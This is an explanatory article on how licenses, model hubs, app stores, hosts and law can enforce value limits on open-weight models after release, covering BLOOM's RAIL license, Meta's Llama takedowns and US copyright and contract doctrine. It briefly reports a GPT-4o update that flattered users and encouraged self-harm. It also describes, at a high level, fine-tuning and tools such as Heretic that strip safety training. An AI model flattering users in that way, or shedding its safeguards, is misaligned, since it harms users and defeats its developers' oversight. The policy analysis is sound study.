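# Enforcing value limits on open-weight AI models after release

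## Open weights, self-hosting and four places to enforce a limit

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training and that shape how it responds to a prompt. Many developers attach rules to such models, for instance against hate speech, sexual images of children or election campaigning. These rules are hard to enforce after release because a person who wants to break them can run their own copy on a machine that no company supervises. Developers, the websites that distribute models, app stores, hosting companies and governments have all tried. It is uncertain whether any of them can enforce limits on a community that runs its own copy, especially when the community's values are illiberal (they deny some people equal standing) but break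 no law.

"Open weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, explains that open-source software usually comes under standard licenses that grant broad rights, while open-weight models often come with custom terms on commercial use, redistribution and deployment. Developers also tend to keep the training data and pipeline to themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defined openness by the availability of the weights alone, so an open-weight model can meet that definition and still prohibit certain uses in its terms.

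### Downloading, running and fine-tuning a model

Self-hosting means running a model from one's own copy of the weights, on hardware one controls. Most people get the weights as a large file from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where users upload and download models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of its two open-weight models takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a system with 16 GB of memory, while the larger takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on a single data-center graphics processor. Inkling 2 Mini, a model with 26.4 billion parameters that the company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, takes up about 20 GB of memory. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that the lab's researchers ran it during a flight on a MacBook Pro in airplane mode, and that it wrote a playable flight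 simulator in a few minutes.

Inkling 2 Mini's larger sibling has 594 billion parameters and needs data-center hardware, according to *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026). But self-hosters give up less ability than one might expect. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January. In August 2025, it had estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the frontier of 6 to 12 months before, though it cautioned that small models often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

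Running a model doesn't change the values its developer gave it. To change them, a user fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of the answers it should give, which shifts the weights so that similar answers become more likely. Popular methods such as LoRA need less computing power because they train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers. Ordinary users change nothing and rely on tools that others have published. Skilled developers fine-tune with methods like LoRA on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a model in full, and actors in the top tier have resources comparable to those of the model's original developer. The interaction between tiers matters more than any one tier, because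 a single capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

The developer's safety training offers little resistance to fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid it, and other research in which harmless, commonly used datasets weakened it by accident. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A stronger defense is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the unwanted material. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out an entire field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, but filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. A plausible reason is that restoring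 a model's grasp of virology requires supplying a great deal of knowledge, while teaching it contempt for a group of people requires only a modest amount of text in the right tone.

### No switch and no log

When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, every prompt passes through them. Users reach the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests, and they normally need an account. The developer can record what they ask, filter the answers and find out who they are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the resulting powers: to update safety filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke access or shut the whole system down. The ordinary penalties are milder, such as the query caps and account bans that Klyman mentions in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*.

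Self-hosting removes these powers because the user stores the weights, chooses the program that loads them, and runs the model on their own processor, all without needing to contact the developer. A developer can publish a content filter alongside the weights, but the filter is a separate program, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI had acknowledged in the model card at launch that determined attackers could retrain the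 models, and that it would have no way to add protections or "to revoke access". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says of open-weight models generally that no "wholesale rollback" of existing copies is possible.

People can also easily copy a model from one account to another. The Hugging Face page *Inkling* is an independent mirror of an earlier Thinking Machines model. Its operator made it with Hugging Face's duplication feature and states that the mirror adds no restrictions on acceptable use beyond those in the model's license, a standard software license called Apache 2.0. If Thinking Machines deleted its original page, that alone would not remove the mirror or any copies people had already saved from either page.

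Developers don't have perfect control over closed models either. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used hosted fine-tuning services to override closed models' safeguards, and Klyman found that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. Still, the developer of a closed model can suspend a customer's account if it discovers a breach.

In a third arrangement, between these two, a firm other than the developer runs an open-weight model for paying customers. Cooley calls these firms managed inference providers. Thinking Machines also sells fine-tuning as a hosted service, called Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company offered its first Inkling model there when it released the weights in July 2026. Customers of such services still use someone else's machines under someone else's terms. Only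 self-hosting removes the intermediary, and Cooley warns its corporate readers that whoever runs the model must then monitor its use and guard against inappropriate content. A company accepts that work as a burden of self-hosting, but a community that rejects the developer's values has no reason to do it.

Developers can still learn about modified versions indirectly by studying the ones people post publicly, but they cannot see those that nobody posts. Researchers are also working on fingerprints for tracing a modified model back to its origin. Tse and colleagues consider these techniques useful but say they do not close the gap in visibility.

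### Criminal output and lawful output

A value limit is a rule about what people may make a model say, favor or help with. Developers usually write such limits into an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses attached to a license or terms of service. These policies mix two kinds of rule that are enforced in different ways.

Some limits cover output that is already a crime. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) gives two British examples. Counterterrorism law covers spreading information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, and a model that could paraphrase a bomb-making manual would probably meet that low threshold. The law on child sexual abuse material extends to "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like indecent photographs of a child. The police can enforce these prohibitions whether or not the developer also bans the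 output.

Other limits cover lawful output that the developer does not want. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found that these limits varied widely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Midjourney barred political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, while Google and Meta did not. Baidu and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, barred content that subverts state power or damages "the honor and interests of the state". The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, had a short list of prohibited uses, mainly harming minors, disinformation and harassment, while Stability AI listed more than 45. Bans on hateful or discriminatory content are common in these policies and often cover speech that is legal where the user lives. Whether a text is lawful also depends on the user's country.

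Most enforcement on record against open-weight models concerns criminal output, mainly sexual imagery. That focus is justified because, according to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Action against lawful but hateful output is rarer. In 2022, for example, Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously racist forum.

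Lessons from the criminal cases therefore don't automatically apply to a lawful doctrine. Failures carry over fairly well, because a method that cannot stop people from making images that could send them to prison will hardly stop them from generating sermons that carry no penalty. Successes carry over less well, since many depend on things that a lawful doctrine does not provide, such as a search warrant or an identifiable victim who complains. Private companies such as model hubs and app stores are a partial exception, since they can remove a lawful model simply because they dislike it. It is uncertain whether they would want to act and how much their action would achieve.

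### The four channels

There are four channels through which someone might enforce a value limit after release, and each touches the user at a different point.

Users accept a model's license when they download it, but the license can limit use only if the developer wrote limits into it. The Responsible AI Licenses, which spread with the language model BLOOM, list forbidden uses, whereas Inkling 2 Mini comes under Apache 2.0, which has no such list. Klyman observed that nobody had yet tested in court whether a developer could enforce the restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, and that few people were paid to try. Klyman also thought that the restrictions could discourage misuse without any enforcement, because most companies and individuals mean no harm and may follow a clear rule. That reasoning is sound for most users but has little force for people who disagree with the rule on principle.

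A model hub acts at the same moment, but it controls whether the file is available. It can remove a model, or require users to log in, accept terms or wait for approval before they download it. Gorwa and Veale described Hugging Face, which held over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal from a hub is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but that motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

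App stores and hosting companies become involved later, when a user offers the model to other people. An app store decides which programs appear in its catalog, and a hosting company rents out the servers that run a website or chatbot. Each has its own terms and can end its relationship with the user without going to court. Neither can enforce a limit on someone who runs a model at home and doesn't offer it to others.

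The law of the place where someone uses the model applies to that person even if they never accepted a license or opened an account. A government can also enforce it through the other channels, by ordering a hub or a host to act. An article published by Tech Policy Press in August 2026 argues that this indirect route is stronger than critics of regulation admit. If the United States outlawed a dangerous model, users would need to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. According to the article, a ban would push such models into the same underground as stolen credit cards, and the main gap in enforcement would be facilities abroad. The argument is persuasive for very large models, which few people can run without a cloud company. It is weaker for a 20 GB file that fits on a laptop and that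 many people may have saved before the ban. It also assumes that the government has grounds to outlaw the model, and a lawful doctrine does not provide them.

### Five questions and an example community

Nine cases show these channels in operation, and the same five questions can be put to each of them:

- Who is bound? The answer may be a person who accepted a contract, a company that distributes models, or everyone in a territory.
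- What triggers action? It may take a crime, a breach of terms, a complaint or a burst of bad publicity.
- How does anyone notice the breach? A public download page is open to inspection, and a conversation on a private laptop is not.
- What is the sanction? Sanctions run from a deleted page or a closed account to damages, fines and prison.
- What still works afterward? Copies may survive the sanction, and so may the ability to fine-tune them and pass them on.

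An invented example extends the answers to lawful but illiberal values. A community of a few hundred people shares the doctrine that some human beings are born inferior to others. A member who can program downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on the group's writings and on sample conversations, until it teaches the doctrine and gives advice based on it. The doctrine is lawful where the members live, and the model neither threatens anyone nor calls for violence. The members are committed, so rules that deter only casual or undecided people will not stop them. They also don't need the most capable model, because one that fits on a laptop is enough for their purpose.

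The community uses its model in three settings. In the first, members run the model on their own computers. Their prompts never leave the machine, so an outsider learns of them only if a member tells someone or somebody examines the computer.

In the second setting, the model runs on a group server, and members log in from their phones. This adds an administrator who can read the logs and shut members out, though he shares their beliefs. If the server is in his house, an internet provider carries the traffic. If he rents it, a hosting company can cancel the contract.

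In the third, the group publishes an app that lets anyone talk to the model. The group now needs an app store's approval and probably a hosting company, and it has to put a name on the developer account. Some of the strangers who use the app will take screenshots and complain.

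## BLOOM and the Responsible AI Licenses

BigScience, an international research collaboration, released the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM in 2022. Anyone could download it, but the license listed 13 forbidden uses, including harassment and discrimination. Other developers soon borrowed those terms, and by January 2024 about a quarter of the licensed models on Hugging Face had such a license. Several leading developers have since dropped these restrictions, so a group that dislikes the restrictions can choose a different model.

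### From proposal to license

Researchers first proposed licenses with behavioral restrictions in 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which first circulated in 2020, makes the case for them. It considers a developer who wants to share a model but objects to some of its possible uses. Ethical guidelines would not bind users, and legislation would take years. The developer could withhold the model, as OpenAI did at first with the full version of GPT-2, but other researchers could then neither check the work nor build on it. The paper proposes a middle course based on intellectual property law. An owner who has the right to keep others from using a work can let them use it on conditions, and can sue anyone who breaks them for breach of contract or infringement.

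The paper also showed how to write the conditions. Contractor and colleagues turned an ethics statement, the Montreal Declaration, into a ban on spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", which restrains users whose purpose the developer rejects. They based other bans on technical fact sheets about a model's weaknesses, to protect people from its mistakes. A weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States, for example, could carry a ban on using it to forecast anywhere else.

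Vague wording was a known danger. The license of JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues observed that most users can convince themselves that they comply. The example community would easily do so because it considers its doctrine true, but its members would find it harder to explain away a ban on a specific act.

Several of the paper's authors belonged to the RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes such licenses. According to the group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, it wrote BLOOM's license with BigScience. An account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the restrictions to the opinions of BigScience's participants, scientific evidence, the European Union's draft AI Act and the uses that BLOOM's documentation had already ruled out.

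### The license clause by clause

BigScience (2022) dated its license May 19 and wrote it as an agreement between the collaboration and each user. In the preamble, the collaboration wrote that it did not aim "to impose its values on potential users" but wanted to protect the community from inappropriate uses of its work.

Users receive a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright license to copy, change and distribute BLOOM, subject to the agreement's other terms. They also receive a separate patent license, which ends if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the model.

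The other terms include the list of forbidden uses, which applies to BLOOM and every derivative of it. BigScience defined derivatives broadly, to include both fine-tuned copies and different models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. Fine-tuning itself counts as a use, so a person who fine-tunes BLOOM for a forbidden purpose can breach the license before anyone uses the new model.

Three of the 13 bans are relevant to a doctrine of human inferiority. Users may not use the model "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". They also may not use it in any way "intended to or which has the effect of discriminating against individuals or groups" on the basis of legally protected characteristics, which in many countries include race and religion. A similar ban covers discrimination based on social behavior or on "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics", so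 it would apply to a doctrine about temperament or intelligence even where no law protects people on those grounds. Both discrimination clauses cover effects as well as intentions, so a user who means no harm can still be in breach.

The rest of the list ranges from breaking the law and exploiting minors to giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Some of these restrictions also cover harmless work. BigScience member yjernite invited comments on the license in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher who hides messages inside ordinary-looking text replied that one clause affected that whole field, because it requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text. The people who wrote the license later advised users in this position to ask the developer for an exemption.

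Anyone who shares BLOOM or a derivative must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever legal agreement covers the copy, give each recipient the license, and mark the files they changed. They may otherwise choose their own terms. Sharing includes offering the model through a website or an API, so the operator of a chatbot must bind its users to the restrictions too. This requirement to pass on the restrictions resembles copyleft, the rule in some open-source licenses that modified versions must stay under the same terms.

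The license has much less on what happens after a breach. No clause ends a user's rights for violating the list of forbidden uses. Paragraph 7 reserves BigScience's right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, and it requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But BigScience has no technical way to restrict or update a copy on someone else's disconnected computer. The sample license that Contractor and colleagues had drafted went much further, allowing a developer to terminate the agreement, demand that the user return or destroy every copy, and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year. BigCode, a later project that built code-writing models, made obeying its own list "a condition to the grants" of rights, which strengthens the argument that a violator has no permission to use the model at all.

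After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether they could redistribute the model, and some other companies' licenses with similar bans allowed research use only. The group therefore introduced the name OpenRAIL for licenses that allow free use, modification and redistribution as long as every copy carries the same bans. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* presents a version of BLOOM's terms that any developer can attach to any model, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was released under a closely related license. The post leaves enforcement to each developer's discretion. It argues that the bans deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because somebody always could, but concedes that a ban alone might not be enough.

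In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) questioned how serious the drafters were about enforcing the license against unethical uses, as opposed to expressing ethical concern.

### Meta's list beside BLOOM's

Large companies wrote their own lists. Meta put an acceptable-use policy into the license of Llama 2, so it bound users as BLOOM's list did. Klyman sorted the bans of 30 developers into 127 categories. Meta's policy covered 44 of them, tying with Stability AI's for the most among developers of open models. Meta banned content that promotes eating disorders and content related to weapons, neither of which BigScience had mentioned.

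The two lists overlap on harassment but use different wording. Meta's users may not "promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of individuals or groups. A sermon that calls a class of people inferior, without addressing or threatening any of them, fits BigScience's word "disparage" better than Meta's wording. Google's policy for its Gemma models, as it stood in 2025, also banned content that "promotes or encourages hatred", but the community would probably answer that it feels no hatred. Each phrase is open to dispute, and a license names no official to settle the dispute outside court.

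Klyman found that developers of open models banned more uses on average than developers of closed models (24.5 versus 20), even though they have far less power to enforce a ban. A possible reason, according to Klyman, is that developers who cannot act against individual users lose little by banning another use. The lists also shift responsibility to users. The Llama licenses require users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model, which gives the company some protection from lawsuits whether or not the policy prevents misuse.

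### How far the terms spread, and who can check them

Adoption was fast at first. Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) found that OpenRAIL's share of licensed repositories on Hugging Face rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to 7% in January 2023. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) counted all RAIL licenses together and found a rise from 1% to 10% over the same period. It put their share at 24%, or 41,700 repositories, by January 2024, when only the Apache license was more common.

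Those numbers somewhat overstate enthusiasm for the licenses. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons, because some of the most popular models did not use them. Image generators were the largest group of RAIL models because of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who publishes a modified version of Stable Diffusion has to keep its use restrictions, so much of the growth probably came from that requirement rather than from each uploader's own choice.

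McDuff and colleagues also examined 77 clauses from seven licenses, including those of BigScience, Llama 2 and the Falcon models. Two of the researchers coded the clauses independently, and the team reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licenses restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Most addressed privacy, but only some covered medicine or military use. Nearly every clause prohibited a use outright.

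The team also interviewed four developers, a very small sample, who had released projects under such licenses. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another said that people struggle to tell one modified license from the next. McDuff and colleagues concluded that developers should choose from a standard set of clauses. They built an online generator that lets developers do this, and people used it to make 308 licenses in its first 14 months.

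It was much harder to learn whether anyone obeyed the terms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, described the tools for this as "severely lacking". Software can detect code under a certain license in a project, but it is less able to show what people do with that code. Small developers may not even be able to find out who uses their models. McDuff and colleagues suggested public boards for complaints, fingerprints in models and watermarks in their output. These would help with a public chatbot but would do little about a model on a private laptop, because someone has to witness misuse to complain about it, and a watermark is useful only if an outsider sees the text.

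Some people also openly breach the duty to pass the bans on. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a May 2026 scan of about 2.9 million models, almost 70% of which carried no license at all. It also points to models that people trained using Llama and then published under the Apache license, which they had no right to do. A court might still hold that the original bans apply to these models, but people who download them see no list of forbidden uses and may reasonably believe that none exists.

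### The open-source objection

Use restrictions conflict with older principles of open source and free software. The definition of open source rules out discrimination against any field of endeavor, and the free software movement counts the freedom to run a program for any purpose among its four basic freedoms. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which promotes that movement, called the Responsible AI Licenses nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree* quotes its reasons at length. The foundation argued that the licenses do not require developers to publish the training data or source code that people need to control their own computing, so a developer can adopt the bans and still hold power over users. It also said a ban can keep people from using a program for the common good.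 It would rather fight injustice by supporting free software and enforcing copyleft.

Others in the movement were less hostile. An essay on the Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* page reports an argument by Wikimedia's John Weitzmann that use restrictions do not work, but asks whether the definition of openness should allow responsible licensing anyway.

Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who co-wrote the license, responded to the general objection three years before the foundation's post. *Responsible AI Licenses* argues that nobody designed open-source licenses with AI models in mind, and that a developer who uses one seems not to care what happens next. A license also carries a norm. Developers widely respect the GPL, a copyleft license, because they understand its principle that those who benefit from shared code should share their improvements. Muñoz Ferrandis expected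 the bans in OpenRAIL licenses to become an established norm in the same way. Everyone who passes the model on would be able to enforce the bans, though "Enforcement is not a duty".

The foundation's point about training data is fair, but it applies equally to an MIT-licensed model whose developer keeps the data secret, so it is not an argument against use restrictions in particular. Its concern about blocking good uses is stronger, as the complaint about hidden messages shows. The weak part of the reply is the comparison with the GPL, because most programmers who follow the GPL belong to a community that values sharing, while the example community has competing norms that its members hold more strongly than any custom among software developers.

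### The return to permissive licenses

Use restrictions have also not become the standard that Muñoz Ferrandis hoped for. McDuff and colleagues' 2025 analysis covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had licenses. RAIL licenses accounted for 12.1% of the licensed models and open-source licenses for 61.5%. The number of RAIL models had nearly doubled since January 2024, to roughly 79,000, but their share had fallen by about half. In RedMonk's 2026 count, OpenRAIL was the third most common license family, after Apache and MIT, and more than two-thirds of licensed models had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative.

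DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the best-known change of terms. It released its V3 model with use restrictions, then released R1, a reasoning model, under the MIT license, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, wrote its own family of licenses with use restrictions, called ImpACT, and applied one to Dolma, a collection of training text. It later moved Dolma to an open data license, which allowed it to release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion also went from use restrictions to an open-source license, but later returned to use restrictions.

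McDuff and colleagues think that developers remain unsure about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. Klyman points to commercial pressure, because a customer's cautious lawyers may recommend a model without restrictions. This is a problem for the argument from deterrence, since the cautious companies most likely to obey a list of bans are also the most likely to avoid a model that has one. A developer who adds the list can therefore lose law-abiding customers without stopping the people it was meant to deter.

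Many prominent open-weight models now come with few or no limits on use. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, with a separate usage policy. McDuff and colleagues listed Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite among the families with open-source licenses and no behavioral clauses. Qwen matters most for fine-tuning because people build on it more often than on any other family, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Some Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and some Mistral models come under a "Modified MIT" license, which RedMonk does not count as open source.

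### What the terms ask of the example community

Suppose the member who can program chooses BLOOM. He would probably breach the license's ban on disparaging others by fine-tuning the model on the doctrine. If the finished model generates advice to refuse someone a job or a home because of their supposed inferiority, that also conflicts with the bans on discrimination. These bans apply even though the doctrine is lawful and members use the model only at home.

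The administrator of the group server would have to require every member to obey a list of restrictions that forbids the server's purpose. The same requirement would apply to every stranger who opened the public app. The group could comply only by giving up the project. If the group ignored the license, BigScience would have to learn of the breach and then decide to pay for a lawsuit. It would be most likely to learn of the app and least likely to learn of the copies on members' own computers.

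The group can avoid the problem by starting from a model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 license. MIT only requires people who redistribute the model to keep the copyright notice and include a copy of the license. Apache 2.0 adds a few requirements, such as marking changed files, but neither license mentions discrimination, harassment or any other value. Apache 2.0 also lets people put new terms on their modified versions, so the group could even publish its model with its own list of forbidden uses, including using it to criticize the doctrine.

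## Meta's Llama and the limits of suing over a license

A developer who finds someone breaking a license can write to the violator, ask a website to remove the files, or sue. Meta has faced this choice several times with its Llama models. It has sent letters and takedown notices, but by 2025 no developer, including Meta, was known to have sued over a use restriction. Developers have reasons to hesitate under American law, starting with doubt about whether anyone can own a model's weights.

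### What Meta did when people broke its terms

In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA models, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole set. The link used BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, so Meta had no central copy to delete. Other people soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face.

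Meta responded with copyright notices. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, protects a website from liability for its users' infringement if the site promptly removes material after such a notice. In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) named one GitHub repository, llama-dl, and alleged that most copies made by other users also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

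The person who posted the material can dispute a takedown notice, and the website may then restore the material unless the complainant goes to court. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* also warns that anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing can owe damages. Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people began contesting its notices, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). The article, by Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley, examines the claims a developer could bring.

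In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta's acceptable-use policy banned military uses. The company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized, but announced no lawsuit. A few days later it opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors. Meta could identify the researchers and what they had done from their published paper, but an American court has little power over a Chinese military academy.

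With Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta restricted who could use the models. Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objects to a clause that denies people and companies based in the European Union the license's rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In AboutCode's copy of the license, the clause follows a list of forbidden uses that includes spam and impersonation. People in the EU may still use finished products that contain the models. The clause has no technical effect, since a copy of Llama 4 downloaded from a mirror runs the same in the EU as elsewhere.

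Meta had more success with a letter to the Heretic project, which makes software for removing refusals from language models and had published modified versions of Llama. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the project deleted these versions from every repository it controlled after a firm representing Meta emailed it a legal notice. The project also opened a mirror in Germany and began looking for ways to keep its other models available without relying on a single provider. The letter worked because Heretic had a public identity and controlled its repositories. Meta could not use it to remove copies that other people had already downloaded, and anyone with the software could modify Llama again.

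Meta then dropped the Llama terms for its next open-weight family, Muse Glimmer, though the older models keep their restrictions. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes the family as designed to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that it has 30 billion parameters and the permissive Apache 2.0 license. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Willison welcomed the change as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

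### Why developers have not sued

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, which ban harmful uses of a model. They saw image generators as a perfect test case. Stable Diffusion's licenses banned harassing or disparaging people, yet many users openly made sexual images of real people without their consent, and no developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that made such images, but under state law, not the licenses.

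Cost is only part of the explanation. Some of these developers are among the world's largest companies, and Henderson and Lemley expect lawyers would take some of the worst cases for free. They think the bigger problem is that the developers might lose.

Suing over a license could also backfire on developers. Most of them trained their models on text collected from websites, sometimes against those websites' terms, so a developer that persuades a court to enforce online terms strictly could help those websites sue it. Meta also has a reason to want strict enforcement, because it tries to stop other companies from scraping Facebook and Instagram.

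### Can anyone own the weights?

Suppose the example community chose a model whose license bans disparaging others, and the developer sues in the United States. The programmer downloaded and fine-tuned the weights, and the other members copied the finished model from him. The developer would like to sue for copyright infringement, because a copyright binds even people who never agreed to the license. To do that, it needs a copyright in something the members copied.

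American copyright law protects original expression by human authors, and Henderson and Lemley think that model weights usually don't qualify. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them automatically to improve the model's predictions. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody writes the individual values. In 2023, the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and concluded that the output was not the prompter's work. Henderson and Lemley argue that training is similar, because even a developer who wants a model to express certain political views collects suitable examples and lets the training process set the numbers.

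Copyright law also excludes any procedure, process or method of operation, however it is expressed. Weights arguably belong in this category because they are instructions for turning an input into an output.

The developer could reply that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people cannot read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas no human-written version of the weights exists. They are also skeptical that a developer could claim the weights as a creative compilation of training data, because developers mostly gather that data from other people's websites and filter it automatically. A developer could point instead to copyrighted text of its own that the model had memorized, but that would support authors and publishers who accuse AI companies of storing their works inside models.

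The software that runs a model probably does qualify for copyright. But it is fairly simple, and the programmer can load the weights with a different program.

The case against copyright in weights is strong, but no court has settled the question. The Copyright Office was discussing AI-generated text and images, and a judge might find more human creativity in designing a training run than in typing a prompt. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lists trained weights as part of "Meta’s proprietary Llama 4", but a company cannot create a copyright by calling something proprietary.

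### Who agreed to the contract?

Without a copyright, the developer's main option is to sue for breach of contract. The developer would first have to show that the programmer accepted the terms. American courts readily enforce "clickwrap" agreements, in which the user clicks to accept. They are less consistent about pages that display a notice near a sign-in button. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, does not enforce terms that are simply posted somewhere on a website.

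The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require a click to accept the license, so a programmer who downloaded a model there probably made a contract, and not having read it would be no defense. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they surveyed, and note that American courts treat such terms as contracts although very few users read them.

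If the programmer instead downloaded the weights from a mirror without having to accept any terms, the developer would have trouble proving that he had agreed to the license. Meta lost a comparable claim in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024). A federal court in California rejected its complaint that a data company had broken its terms by scraping Facebook and Instagram, because the company could reach the public pages without logging in.

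The other members are in an even better position. A contract binds the people who made it, and these members got the model from the programmer without dealing with the developer. Henderson and Lemley mention cases in which courts let terms accompany a piece of software and bind later users, but note that courts generally disfavor such restrictions on things the seller does not own. If the license required the programmer to pass on the bans and he didn't, the developer might sue him, but that would not mean the other members had agreed to the bans.

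### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a programmer who clicked to accept the terms has a defense. In the United States, courts enforce contracts under state law, but federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Lawyers call this preemption. It can apply even when the material has no copyright protection, because otherwise a company could use its terms to restrict material that Congress left free for everyone to use. Many courts ask whether the state-law claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim.

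Courts disagree about whether a person's agreement to a contract is enough. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a buyer made commercial use of a database whose license forbade it. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, enforced the license, reasoning that a copyright restricts everyone, while a two-party contract restricts only the people who agree to it. A developer suing the programmer would want a court that follows this decision.

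The programmer would prefer *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying their transcriptions into search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of use. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control the reproduction and adaptation of text, which copyright law governs. A developer without a copyright in its weights would be in much the same position if it complained that people had copied them.

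*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) supports the programmer on a broader ground. The company behind X, formerly Twitter, sued a firm that scraped and sold public posts. Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, asked whether enforcing the company's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He found three conflicts:

- X held only a nonexclusive license to its users' posts but wanted to exclude others from copying them.
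- Its terms would have prevented copying that the law permits as fair use.
- It was claiming control over material, such as user names, that copyright leaves to the public.

Alsup concluded that X was building a private copyright system through terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. His ruling does not bind other judges, but it is especially relevant to Meta because the Llama licenses specify California law and courts.

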